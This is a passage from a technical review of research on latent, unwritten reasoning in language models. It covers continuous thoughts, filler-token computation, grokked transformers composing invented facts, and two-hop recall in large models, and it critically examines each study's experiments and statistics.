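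The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. The models learned to use their thoughts on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, but were tested on exam questions and harmful requests. Nothing in their training taught them to use the thoughts on those tasks, and many exam questions require a fact rather than a chain of steps. The comparison with written steps is also uneven, because written steps taken from another question can directly state a wrong answer.

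Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 with Coconut on exam questions where the correct option was C 75% of the time. After this training, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on balanced data. The model clearly learned the bias, but the experiment didn't include a model trained on written steps, which might have learned it too.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) avoided the mismatch between training and test by testing models on the kinds of problem they had been trained on. They used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, some of which they trained themselves. They replaced one thought at a time with a vector of zeros, let the model continue from there, and counted how often the answer changed.

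On the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, removing a single thought changed at least 10 to 20% of answers in several models. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Some thoughts, often those in the middle, mattered much more than others. Coconut models were generally more sensitive to removal than CODI models built on the same base, and stronger base models were less sensitive than weaker ones.

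These thoughts affect the answers, but we can't tell what they contain by replacing them with zeros. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the model normally receives, so some answers may have changed because the input was strange rather than because a value was missing.

Li and colleagues also traced how a change in one thought affects later ones. They zeroed thought t, read out the answer early at a later thought s, and measured how far its probabilities had moved:

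W(t, s) = average of KL(p_s ‖ p_s with thought t set to zero).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Changing a written step usually affected the next step most. Changing a thought often had its largest effect further along than the next thought, and in Coconut, changing an early thought often affected the last one most. This counts against the idea that each thought carries out one step and passes its result to the next.

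### Edits that steer the answer

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of the written steps. They studied Coconut and CODI models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each with six thoughts. A linear map could turn the thoughts into close approximations of a model's hidden states at the end of each written step. This again shows only that the information can be read out, so they also tried several interventions to test whether the model uses it.

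| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Remove all but the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought towards one from a similar solved problem | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought in the direction that favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Use another problem's thoughts | 2.5% |
| Use another problem's written steps | 95.0% |

On average, the two edits made the correct answer between two and three times as likely. But the second edit uses the correct answer to calculate the direction, so it may add information that the thought didn't contain. Both edits also changed more answers than removing the thoughts did. Editing a thought can therefore be an effective way to change the model's answer even if the model doesn't normally get much from that thought.

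The other numbers suggest that it doesn't. Almost 90% of answers stayed the same with no thoughts. Transplanting thoughts from another problem changed even fewer answers than removing them, so the model may need the usual kind of vector in those positions, while which problem it came from matters little. Chang and colleagues report that these transplants pushed the model towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, which they interpret as the transfer of a reasoning plan. But if this figure counts every push towards or away from that answer, however small, about half would go towards it by chance.

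The studies' conclusions conflict more than their results do. Liang and Pan's network had only three layers and no earlier training, and its task required the middle value, so it needed the thoughts. A model with billions of parameters may be able to solve many of its test problems without any thoughts, in which case changing them will have little effect. This would also explain why stronger base models were less sensitive in Li and colleagues' tests. To find out what thoughts do in a large model, researchers would have to choose problems that it solves only with them, then swap in a different middle value and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

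### Computing over dots

Some models get better at answering without written steps if the prompt has a row of dots between the question and the answer. The dots carry no information, but the network computes a hidden state at each of them, and the answer position can attend to those states. The dots allow more parallel computation but don't add sequential steps, as continuous thoughts do.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that a 2023 study found no benefit from such filler tokens in the commercial models of the time. In 2024, other researchers taught small transformers to use them, but only with specially designed training. More recent models benefit without such training, as Brauer and colleagues found in two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The table gives accuracy without filler and with a substantial amount of it.

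| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact (the age at which Mozart died plus 93) | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two facts (the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give the last letter of an unnamed word | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Counting up from 1 worked about as well as dots, while numbers in scrambled order helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected, because a hidden state can't use text that comes after it.

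With the logit lens, the researchers could read intermediate values at the dots. For tungsten and carbon, these would be the atomic numbers, 74 and 6, and their sum, 80. The first number tended to appear at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model seems to have recalled the facts and failed to add them.

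Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses the values that can be read out. They replaced the vectors stored at the dots (the KV cache), which the answer position can read, with those from another question. For questions that add a number to a fact, they used 500 pairs with the same number but different facts. After the swap, the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and it became the model's answer in 13% of cases. For the chains of equations, it rose from 236th to 15th place and became the model's answer in 6.4% of cases.

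These full swaps are rare compared with the 70 to 90% in Liang and Pan's small network. The large models can still attend to the original question and can often solve the problem without any filler, so the dots are only one of several sources for the answer. But if the swap had only caused damage, the other question's specific answer would be unlikely to rise by a hundred places or more.

For sums of two facts, the researchers also tested whether the positions where a number is readable are the ones that affect the answer. Swapping only the 12 positions where the first number was readable in at least 15% of examples produced 93% of the effect of swapping all the filler. Swapping the other 41 positions had little effect and never changed the answer to that of the other question. So here the model uses the readable copies, unlike the CODI network in its last thoughts.

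They then tried to recover the hidden values without knowing what to look for. They collected the 50 tokens that the logit lens scored highest across all the dots, relative to other examples, and asked a language model what numbers or concepts the network had been working on. For sums of two facts in DeepSeek V3, the language model's top two guesses were the two numbers in 82% of cases. Without the language model, the top two numeric tokens were the two numbers in only 35%.

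Like a probe, a judge can work out some of the answer itself. If "tungsten" is on the list, the judge can pick out 74 because that is tungsten's atomic number. When the researchers removed everything but the numbers, the judge's score fell to 36%. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39%, so the judge needed both the words and the numbers. For the equations, which give no such context, the judge added almost nothing, but the network's middle value was still among the top two numbers in 82% of cases.

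The search also depended on knowing how the models store their values. Both models often stored the names of cities and elements in Chinese, even though the questions were in English, so the researchers had to count matches in either language. All these tasks have intermediate values that can be expressed as a single word or number. The logit lens would also miss any computation done in the attention patterns.

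## Whether grokked networks apply a rule to facts they have never combined

It's hard to tell whether a large language model combines two facts or remembers the answer, because nobody can check everything in its training text. Researchers avoid this problem by training small networks from scratch on invented facts, so they know which facts a network has seen and which it has seen combined. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to test whether a network that has learned to combine some of its facts can also combine the rest.

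In their example, Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964. The network gets the tokens "Barack", "wife" and "born in", and has to answer "1964" immediately. The question doesn't name Michelle, who is called the bridge entity. The network could apply a rule, looking up Barack's wife and then her year of birth, or it could memorize "1964" as the answer to this particular question. If it has the rule, it should answer correctly as soon as it has learned both facts, even if neither appeared in a two-step question during training.

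### Perfect on some facts, zero on others

The experiment used 40,000 random facts. Each of 2,000 entities had 20 relations, from a set of 200, that linked it to randomly chosen entities. The researchers showed the network 2,000 of these facts only on their own (the isolated facts). They showed it the other 38,000 both on their own and in two-step questions (the combined facts).

These facts allow about 800,000 two-step questions (2,000 × 20 × 20). About 722,000 of them use two combined facts, and the main training set contained 273,600 of those, or 7.2 for every combined fact. About 2,000 questions use two isolated facts, and the training set contained none.

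An eight-layer GPT-2-type transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions about facts it had seen combined with others in training. After about 50 times as much further training, its accuracy on these questions rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalization is called grokking, and Nanda and colleagues studied it in modular addition. On questions that combined two facts seen only in isolation, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

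Memorization alone doesn't explain the network's success on new questions, because with 2,000 entities to choose from, a network that had only memorized answers would get almost none right. But the network fails on questions that combine isolated facts, even though it recalls those facts correctly when asked about them directly, so a general rule doesn't fit the results either.

Training on more two-step questions per combined fact made the network generalize sooner, but its accuracy on isolated facts stayed at zero. With 18 questions per combined fact, it got 96.7% of new questions right before it had finished fitting the training data, though at that ratio the training set contains about 95% of all possible questions about combined facts. Adding entities while keeping the ratio constant made no real difference. Larger networks needed fewer training steps, but their accuracy on isolated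 facts also stayed at zero.

### Two lookups in a row

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and a form of activation patching to see how the network answers. For the patching, they replaced a hidden state with one from a run that had a different token at that position, such as "mother" instead of "wife", and counted how often the answer changed across 300 questions.

After grokking, the network answers in two stages. By layer 5, the hidden state at "wife" represents Michelle. The hidden state at "born in" still represents only the relation, and changing "Barack" or "wife" has no effect on it. The layers above then combine the two and produce 1964.

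At the start of grokking, when the network still failed on nearly all new questions, the bridge entity, Michelle, was already readable from the hidden state at "wife". Swapping that hidden state hardly affected the answer then, but the effect grew strongly during grokking, while Michelle remained readable. So the network probably went straight from the three tokens to the answer at first, and only gradually learned to look up the second fact in its upper layers.

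Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) explain in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* why the bridge entity can be readable so early. The state at "wife" can't depend on later tokens, so it is the same whether the text stops there or goes on with "born in". Training on the single fact forces that position to produce Michelle. The bridge entity should therefore be readable in any network that has learned the first fact this way, even if it can't answer two-step questions. In their eight-layer network, the logit lens identified the bridge entity for 92.1% of combined facts while the network was still memorizing, and for 98.8% once it could answer new questions.

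They also used a more demanding swap to test what the hidden state does. Suppose one question asks when Barack's wife was born and another asks for the home town of Ada's boss. Copying the state at "wife" over the state at "boss" should make the network answer with Michelle's home town, which isn't the answer to either question. Such swaps almost never worked during memorization but did later, mainly in the middle layers at the first relation. This is good evidence that the network applies a rule to the facts it has practised combining, because its upper layers can look up a relation for whichever entity they receive.

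A network may also use a bridge entity that isn't readable. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues presented the facts to be combined only within two-step questions, never on their own. For a while, the network could still name some of the bridge entities when asked directly, but it lost this ability while its accuracy on new two-step questions kept rising. It seems to have started representing the bridge entity in a form that its output layer couldn't decode.

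### Why two lookups win over memorizing

Wang and colleagues explain grokking by comparing how much a network has to store to memorize answers and to work them out with two lookups. Memorizing requires storing all the individual facts and the answer to every training question. A network that does two lookups doesn't need to store answers to particular questions, but it needs the facts in its lower layers for the first step and another copy in its upper layers for the second.

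| Method | Items to store |
|---|---|
| Memorizing | 40,000 + 7.2 × 38,000 = 313,600 |
| Two lookups | at most 2 × 40,000 = 80,000 |

As in modular addition, the network memorizes first. Weight decay and the optimizer's tendencies then slowly move it to the simpler method, which here is two lookups.

The argument also predicts what speeds up grokking. With N facts, 95% of them combined, and φ training questions per combined fact, memorizing takes N(1 + 0.95φ) items and two lookups take at most 2N. The ratio between them is

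(1 + 0.95φ) / 2,

which doesn't depend on N. It is about 4 when φ is 7.2 and about 9 when φ is 18. More questions per fact should therefore speed up grokking, while more facts at the same ratio should make no difference, and this is what happened. Stronger weight decay also sped it up.

Counting items measures complexity only roughly, since it ignores how many weights each item takes. But the same reasoning explains the failure on isolated facts. The layers of a standard transformer have separate weights, so the upper layers can't look up a fact stored only in the lower layers. Training puts a fact into the upper layers only if some training question requires it as a second step. No training question uses an isolated fact this way, so a second copy would take up space without improving training performance.

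The hidden states are consistent with this explanation. On questions about isolated facts, layer 5 contains the correct bridge entity and relation, as it does for combined facts. The network completes the first step but has no stored fact to use for the second. It has learned a two-step procedure that works only with facts it has stored in both places.

### Comparing two ages

If the missing copy is the problem, the network should be able to use isolated facts in a task that doesn't need a second copy. Wang and colleagues studied such a task, in which the network had to compare two entities on one attribute, for example whether Anna is younger than Ben, older, or the same age. They gave 1,000 entities a value for each of 20 attributes, with 20 possible values per attribute. Of these 20,000 facts, 10% were isolated.

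The network again generalized only after long training, but this time it also succeeded on facts it had never combined in training. Its lower layers look up both ages at once, each at the position of that person's name. The upper layers compare the ages and choose between "younger", "contemporary" and "older". The network prepares these options separately from the attribute. Neither lookup needs the result of the other, so both can use the same layers and the same copy of the facts. The researchers found this parallel solution again in a version of the task with a large search space.

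The network clearly applies the comparison to facts it has never combined, but it may do so by looking up each pair of values in a table. Twenty values allow 400 ordered pairs, or 8,000 cases across the 20 attributes, and training included about 130,000 comparisons, around 16 per case. Training therefore covered the pairs of values, even though the isolated facts never appeared in comparison questions. Such a table would still be far more general than a memorized answer for each pair of people, because it would work for any two people.

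### Only the second fact has to be familiar

The original test on composition used questions in which both facts were isolated, so it couldn't show which fact caused the difficulty. Ye and colleagues also tested questions in which only one fact was isolated, with the same numbers of entities, relations and facts.

| First fact | Second fact | Possible questions | Result in a standard transformer |
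|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | about 722,000 | Learned after long training |
| Isolated | Combined | about 38,000 | Learned later still |
| Combined | Isolated | about 38,000 | Not learned |
| Isolated | Isolated | about 2,000 | Not learned |

The results fit the storage argument, since an isolated fact sits in the lower layers, where the first step needs it. To test the role of the second step, the researchers removed every training question that used certain combined facts second, but kept showing those facts on their own and as first steps. The network then failed on new questions that needed these facts second, and did as well as before on everything else. The more often a fact appeared as a second step in training, the earlier the network learned to answer new questions that used it that way.

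Success with an isolated first fact also depends on the training data. It appeared when 20% of the facts were isolated, but not when 50% or 70% were. The researchers explain this by how the network's hidden states change during training. Different facts can lead to Michelle, and in a network that generalizes, the hidden states they produce for her become similar. This happens first for combined facts and later for isolated ones, if combined facts are common enough.

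Ye and colleagues call this success "illusory" because it relies on single facts and two-step questions starting with the same two tokens. That seems too harsh, since a two-step rule needs a representation of Michelle that doesn't depend on how the network arrived at her, and the network has one. The case for memorizing is stronger for the second step, where the network must have been trained on each fact in that role.

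Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked at what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the network reads "Michelle, born in", its lower layers find 1964, and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to do that lookup themselves. A linear map could predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-step questions. This suggests that for single facts the upper layers do little more than translate the lower layers' result.

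The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, using hidden states for the entity and the relation as input instead of tokens. This training included no two-step questions, yet it substantially improved accuracy on both kinds of question the network had failed before. So the network had already learned to chain two lookups, and mainly lacked the facts in a form its upper layers could use.

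### Giving the second step access to the facts

Both steps can also use the same copy of the facts. Wang and colleagues gave the upper four layers of their network the same weights as the lower four, and trained it with 12.6 questions per combined fact. Accuracy on isolated facts then rose, though much later than on combined ones.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied this further in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* with recurrent-depth models, which apply the same layers repeatedly. They used a block of four layers and the same numbers of entities, relations and facts. The block is an ordinary four-layer transformer when applied once, and it failed completely on isolated facts. It learned to answer questions about them after about 7,000 passes through the data when applied twice, and after about 2,000 when applied four times. A standard eight-layer transformer, which does as much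 computation as the block applied twice, stayed at zero accuracy. Its hidden states contained the bridge entity for isolated facts, but it couldn't carry out the second step.

The recurrent models succeeded with isolated facts only after reaching near-perfect accuracy on combined ones. Shared weights alone don't explain this delay. A network learns a fact about Michelle from the token "Michelle", but in a two-step question the second round starts from a hidden state the first round computed. These two inputs probably have to become similar enough for the same weights to handle both, and this takes training.

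Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got the same result without shared weights by keeping the standard eight-layer transformer and changing the training data. In "Barack, wife, born in", the hidden state for Michelle forms at the second token, and "born in" is the third. In the single fact "Michelle, born in", both are one position earlier. They therefore added a second version of each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, so that Michelle and "born in" had the same positions as in the two-step example.

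The experiment used a smaller set of facts, with 200 entities and 20 relations. After long training, the network correctly answered every test question about isolated facts, even though none of these facts had appeared in a two-step question during training. It failed when only the isolated facts had a version with a placeholder, and partly succeeded when all of the combined facts and only some of the isolated ones had such a version. When training included no two-step questions, the network couldn't answer them even for combined facts.

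These results support the view that grokked networks apply a rule. Ye and colleagues had concluded that a network must see a fact as the second step of a two-step question, but seeing the fact alone in the right position can apparently be enough if combined facts also appear there. Venuto and Venuto suspect that the combined facts link the new format to the two-step procedure. They didn't check whether the trained network's upper layers now stored the isolated facts. On a set as large as the original one, the network improved but hadn't reached full accuracy when training ended.

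### What written steps change

A network that writes "Michelle" before its answer doesn't need a second copy of the facts, because in the next forward pass it can look up her year of birth as it would any single fact. If the storage argument is right, written steps should solve the problem of isolated facts.

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer networks with and without written steps on several tasks with invented facts. They kept 10% of the 1,000 entities entirely out of the combined training examples. The table shows final-answer accuracy on those entities when the training data had 12.6 combined examples per single fact. For sorting, a partly correct list earns partial credit.

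| Task | With written steps | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Find the highest or lowest of three values | 96% | 91% |
| Sort three entities | 92% | 18% |
| Sort four entities | 83% | 4% |
| Combine two facts in sequence | 100% | 0% |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% |

The results for comparing three values and for combining two facts match the storage argument's prediction. Comparison works with or without written steps because the lookups can happen in parallel. Combining facts in sequence fails completely without written steps, but with them the network generalizes within 3,000 training steps. The network has evidently stored the isolated facts and can apply the two-step rule when each lookup starts from a token.

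The network fails at sorting without written steps, even though it could look up all the values in parallel, as it does for comparison. A missing second copy is therefore not the only obstacle. Written steps don't always help. In the last task, the network wrote the lists of candidates correctly in 93% of cases and then almost always failed to pick the entity that appeared on both lists.

Training on written steps also doesn't guarantee that the network uses them. On comparison and sorting, the networks went through a phase when they often gave the right answer after wrong steps. The steps and answers became consistent later, and this took longer on harder tasks. Pengmei and colleagues see the mismatch as a temporary shortcut, since the networks learned to produce correct steps faster than correct answers and so already had the knowledge they needed.

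The study didn't go on to delete the written steps, as stepwise internalization does. If it had, the network's later layers would have had to do the second lookup once "Michelle" was gone from the text. Training would have stored only the combined facts in those layers, so the network would probably have failed again on the isolated ones. Success with written steps is therefore weak evidence that the same network could apply the rule without them.

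### Grokking without the bridge entity

In all these studies, a late rise in accuracy came with signs of a two-step path inside the network. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can happen without the other, using networks with shared weights and 18 training questions per combined fact.

With ordinary training data, the network fitted its training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, its middle layers began to contain the correct bridge entity for questions about isolated facts. The network did not reliably use these bridge entities to reach the answer until after a million steps.

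The researchers then added questions that paired each isolated fact needed in the test with a combined fact. When the isolated facts appeared both as first and as second steps in these questions, the network learned to answer the test questions within 300,000 training steps, and the bridge entity was readable every time it answered correctly. The network had still never seen two isolated facts combined, so it was applying a rule, but it no longer needed a long period of grokking.

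When the added questions used the isolated facts only as second steps, accuracy again rose long after the network had fitted its training data, as in ordinary grokking. But when the network answered correctly, its middle layers no longer contained the correct bridge entity. The researchers call this "fake grokking".

The logit lens alone can't show that this network skipped the bridge entity, since Ye and colleagues' experiment suggests a network can use one in a form the output layer can't translate. In a further test that gives better evidence, the researchers trained the finished networks on 2,000 new single facts, along with 8,000 old facts and the two-step questions those old facts support. The network with "fake grokking" memorized the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. Its high accuracy on the earlier test seems to have depended on the particular facts it had trained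 on, which favours the memorizing reading.

The networks with a readable path did better, but only when the new fact came first. In that case, they found the correct bridge entity and immediately completed the second step with an old fact. When the new fact came second, they still found the bridge entity but failed to answer, even though their layers shared weights. He and colleagues report that these networks would need another period of grokking, or many more training examples with the new facts, to use those facts as second steps.

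## Whether language models find and use the middle step of a two-hop question

Small networks can learn to look up one invented fact and then another, at least with plenty of practice in training. Language models learn real facts from ordinary text, which isn't designed to teach this skill. To test whether they learn it anyway, researchers give them prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A model that takes two steps would first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder (the bridge entity) and then recall that his mother's name was Lula.

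### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two steps separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer".

To measure the first step, they applied the logit lens at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their score for recall is the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name:

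recall(x) = log P(first token of "Stevie Wonder" | x),

where x is the hidden state at a given layer. They compared this score with the one for a changed prompt, about the singer of "Thriller" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the description made no difference to the model, recall of Stevie Wonder would be higher in the original prompt only half the time.

The second step needs its own test, because a model could recall Stevie Wonder and then make no use of him. Yang and colleagues compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They call the similarity between the two "consistency", and calculate it as the average cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, with a minus sign. They then moved the hidden state slightly in the direction that raises recall fastest:

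x + α∇recall(x).

If consistency rises as α increases from zero, stronger recall of Stevie Wonder brings the model's answer closer to the one it would give if the prompt named him. The table gives the results at the best layer.

| How often the test succeeds | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher with the right song | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Recall is higher with the right relation | 50% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
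| Consistency rises with recall | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Yang and colleagues call the evidence substantial for the first step and moderate for the second. Larger models recalled the bridge entity more reliably but were no better at using it. If the change to the hidden state has a random effect whenever the model doesn't use the bridge entity, the 64% pass rate would mean that the model uses it in about 28% of prompts and passes by luck in half of the remaining 72%.

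In the 7B model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. But two independent tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed on about 45% of prompts, so the combined figure adds little evidence that the two steps form a single path.

The second test records only the direction of the effect, so a tiny rise in consistency counts as much as a large one. It could also miss real use of the bridge entity, because it changes one layer at one position and moves the hidden state towards a form that the output layer can read. Ye and colleagues' small networks seemed to use bridge entities in a form that the output layer couldn't read. Yang and colleagues think their results may be a lower bound.

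The averages also hide large differences between types of prompt. In all three models, when the prompt asked for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the first test succeeded at least 92% of the time with the right anthem, and the second at least 82%. The bridge entity there is a country, and models have probably read many facts about countries. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts, the rate expected if each test succeeded 80% of the time.

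### A second lookup that starts too late

Models are good at the first step but much worse at the second. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) suggest that this may be because the network finds the bridge entity in a layer after which it can no longer look up the second fact. They studied six Llama and Pythia models on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

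The researchers read hidden states with a method called Patchscopes. They take a separate prompt that contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by an "x". They replace the hidden state at the "x" with the one they want to read, then let the model continue the text. If the model describes John Lennon, the researchers conclude that the inserted hidden state represents him.

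For questions the models answered correctly, this method found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 46 to 75% of cases, mostly in early layers. It found the answer at the last token in 71 to 86% of cases, in later layers on average. Further tests, including one that blocked attention from the last token to "Imagine", suggested the information moves between these positions mainly in the middle layers.

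The second lookup would then have to rely on facts stored in the upper layers. The grokked networks had the same problem with isolated facts. To test the explanation, Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and ran the rest of the network again. This procedure, back-patching, gives the network more layers in which to finish and access to facts stored in the lower layers.

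They tried it on questions that the model got wrong even though it could recall both facts. The last two columns of the table show how often at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer.

| Model (layers) | Bridge first readable, right answers | Bridge first readable, wrong answers | Fixed by back-patching at "Imagine" | Fixed by back-patching at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
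| Llama 2 7B (32) | layer 8.9 | layer 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | layer 7.7 | layer 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | layer 8.9 | layer 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | layer 27.1 | layer 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | layer 5.4 | layer 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | layer 5.0 | layer 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The success rates are high, but each question gets many attempts. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. If "Yoko Ono" was already a close second among the model's candidates, some of these changes might put it first even if they didn't help the lookup. It would help to know how often hidden states from unrelated questions also put the correct answer first. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, since only some pairs of layers work and these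 aren't known in advance.

The layers in the table also only partly support the idea that the bridge entity comes too late. In four of the six models, it appeared at a later layer for wrong answers than for right ones, though the difference was less than one layer in one of them. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers. Lateness may explain some failures, but probably not most.

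In Patchscopes, the inserted hidden state passes through more layers before the model writes its description, and those layers could do the lookup. So if a state from layer 9 makes the model describe John Lennon, the model can find him from that state, but it may not have found him by layer 9 when it answered the original question.

### When the answer appears before the middle steps

The order of the steps looks different in longer questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with two, three and four hops. A three-hop question might ask for the capital of the country where a certain book's author was born, so the model needs the author, then the country, then the capital. The study tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions that the models answered correctly and whose separate facts they could also recall.

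If each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, the final answer should appear in a later layer than any bridge entity. The next table shows the average layer at which each of these first became readable. "Subject" is the item named in the question, here the book.

| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Last bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
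| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | same | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | same | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

For two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears in an earlier layer than the answer, as Biran and colleagues describe. In Llama 3 8B, however, the answer to three-hop questions appears almost three layers before the last bridge entity, and the answer to four-hop questions appears before the first. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. It is less clear in GPT-J, whose four-hop averages come from only 42 questions.

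They suggest that the early layers retrieve many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. A model given "the capital of the country" could retrieve several capitals before it has identified the country. In this account, an answer retrieved before the middle step is resolved can still affect the final choice.

To check whether it does, they ran the network with noise added to the subject, copied single activations from that run into a normal one, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Early activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject in GPT-J, especially for longer questions, but much less than those at the subject in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B is also the model in which the answer most clearly appears too early, so its early answers may be another case of information that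 researchers can read out but that has little effect.

Reading hidden states from early layers is also error-prone, since the model may produce a relevant name by accident. Liu and colleagues filtered out suspicious descriptions, and the inversion in Llama 3 8B's four-hop questions remained. Still, the layers that produce the description may have done part of the computation themselves, so an answer read from an early layer is weaker evidence against step-by-step lookup than it seems. The same problem weakens the evidence for step-by-step lookup when "John Lennon" is read from an early layer.

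Liu and colleagues also interpret back-patching differently: they think it works because it restores knowledge about the answer to the early layers. The success rates alone are consistent with both this explanation and the one that back-patching gives the model a second chance at a late lookup.

### Right answers without a bridge entity

All these tests assume that the model needs the bridge entity to answer, but it may not. Biran and colleagues describe two ways a model could answer "Yoko Ono" without identifying John Lennon. It may associate "Imagine" with her because texts often mention the two together, or it may associate "the spouse of the performer" with her because she is a well-known answer to that sort of question.

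They filtered out such cases by testing each model on the question with part of it removed. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or to "The spouse of the performer is", they dropped the original question for that model. This removed 10 to 14% of their 82,020 questions.

The filter catches a shortcut only when one association is strong enough to produce the answer by itself. For example, "Imagine" alone might make Yoko Ono the model's third choice, and "spouse of the performer" alone might make her its fifth, but the two associations together could make her its first. The question would then pass the filter even though the model never used the middle step, John Lennon.

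A stricter method would remove every question whose subject and answer appear together in the training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that text on that scale is hard to search. They also cite earlier work finding that memorized answers explain much, but not all, of models' success without written steps. They avoided the problem by teaching language models invented facts.

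### Two invented facts

The researchers made up 693 chains of two facts and trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them. In a typical chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is which city Russ's spouse was born in.

For 450 of the chains, the training data included both facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts. With 30 wordings of each item, this made 68,580 training examples. The test used the two-hop questions about those 243 chains.

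The models learned the separate facts almost perfectly, and could usually combine them if they wrote "Hay" first. Without written steps, all four did no better than guessing. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability the models gave to the correct city, which was about the same as for cities taken at random from other test questions. If the models had combined the facts even weakly, the correct city should have been slightly more probable.

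This result shows that the order of layers can't be the only obstacle. If training stored each fact in a random layer, the fact about Russ would come before the one about Hay about half the time, so a network limited only by layer order should get about half of the questions right.

Balesni and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3 8B store the first facts in earlier layers than the second facts. They trained it on the first facts by changing only layers 0 to 12, then on the second facts by changing only layers 12 to 24, and finally on two-hop questions by changing all layers. Accuracy stayed at chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written steps, so this is an imperfect test of the layer explanation.

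In another experiment, they rewarded the model for representing Hay in layer 10 when it read a question about Russ's spouse. They added a second term to the loss:

L = L_text + c · L_bridge,

where L_text is the usual loss on the text, L_bridge measures how poorly the hidden state represents the bridge entity, and c sets its weight. They tried two versions of L_bridge, one based on the logit lens and the other on similarity to the token's input vector.

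A similar hint about running sums was enough to teach the two-layer network multiplication, but neither version of the hint helped here. The model learned to represent bridge entities only for its training questions. Because it never had bridge entities such as Hay available in layer 10 for the test questions, the experiment can't show what a model would have done with them.

Training may have included too little practice on two-hop questions. Each chain of two facts came with one two-hop question, or half a question per fact, while the main grokking experiment by Wang and colleagues had 7.2 questions per combined fact and far longer training. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may have been too low, but add that nobody knows whether ordinary text has a higher one.

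### When the models succeed

The same researchers got better results when they put both facts of a chain in the same training document. Llama 3 8B then answered some of the two-hop questions without written steps. This is poor evidence of two-step reasoning, because a model trained on a document that mentions Russ and then Showing also learns to link the two directly.

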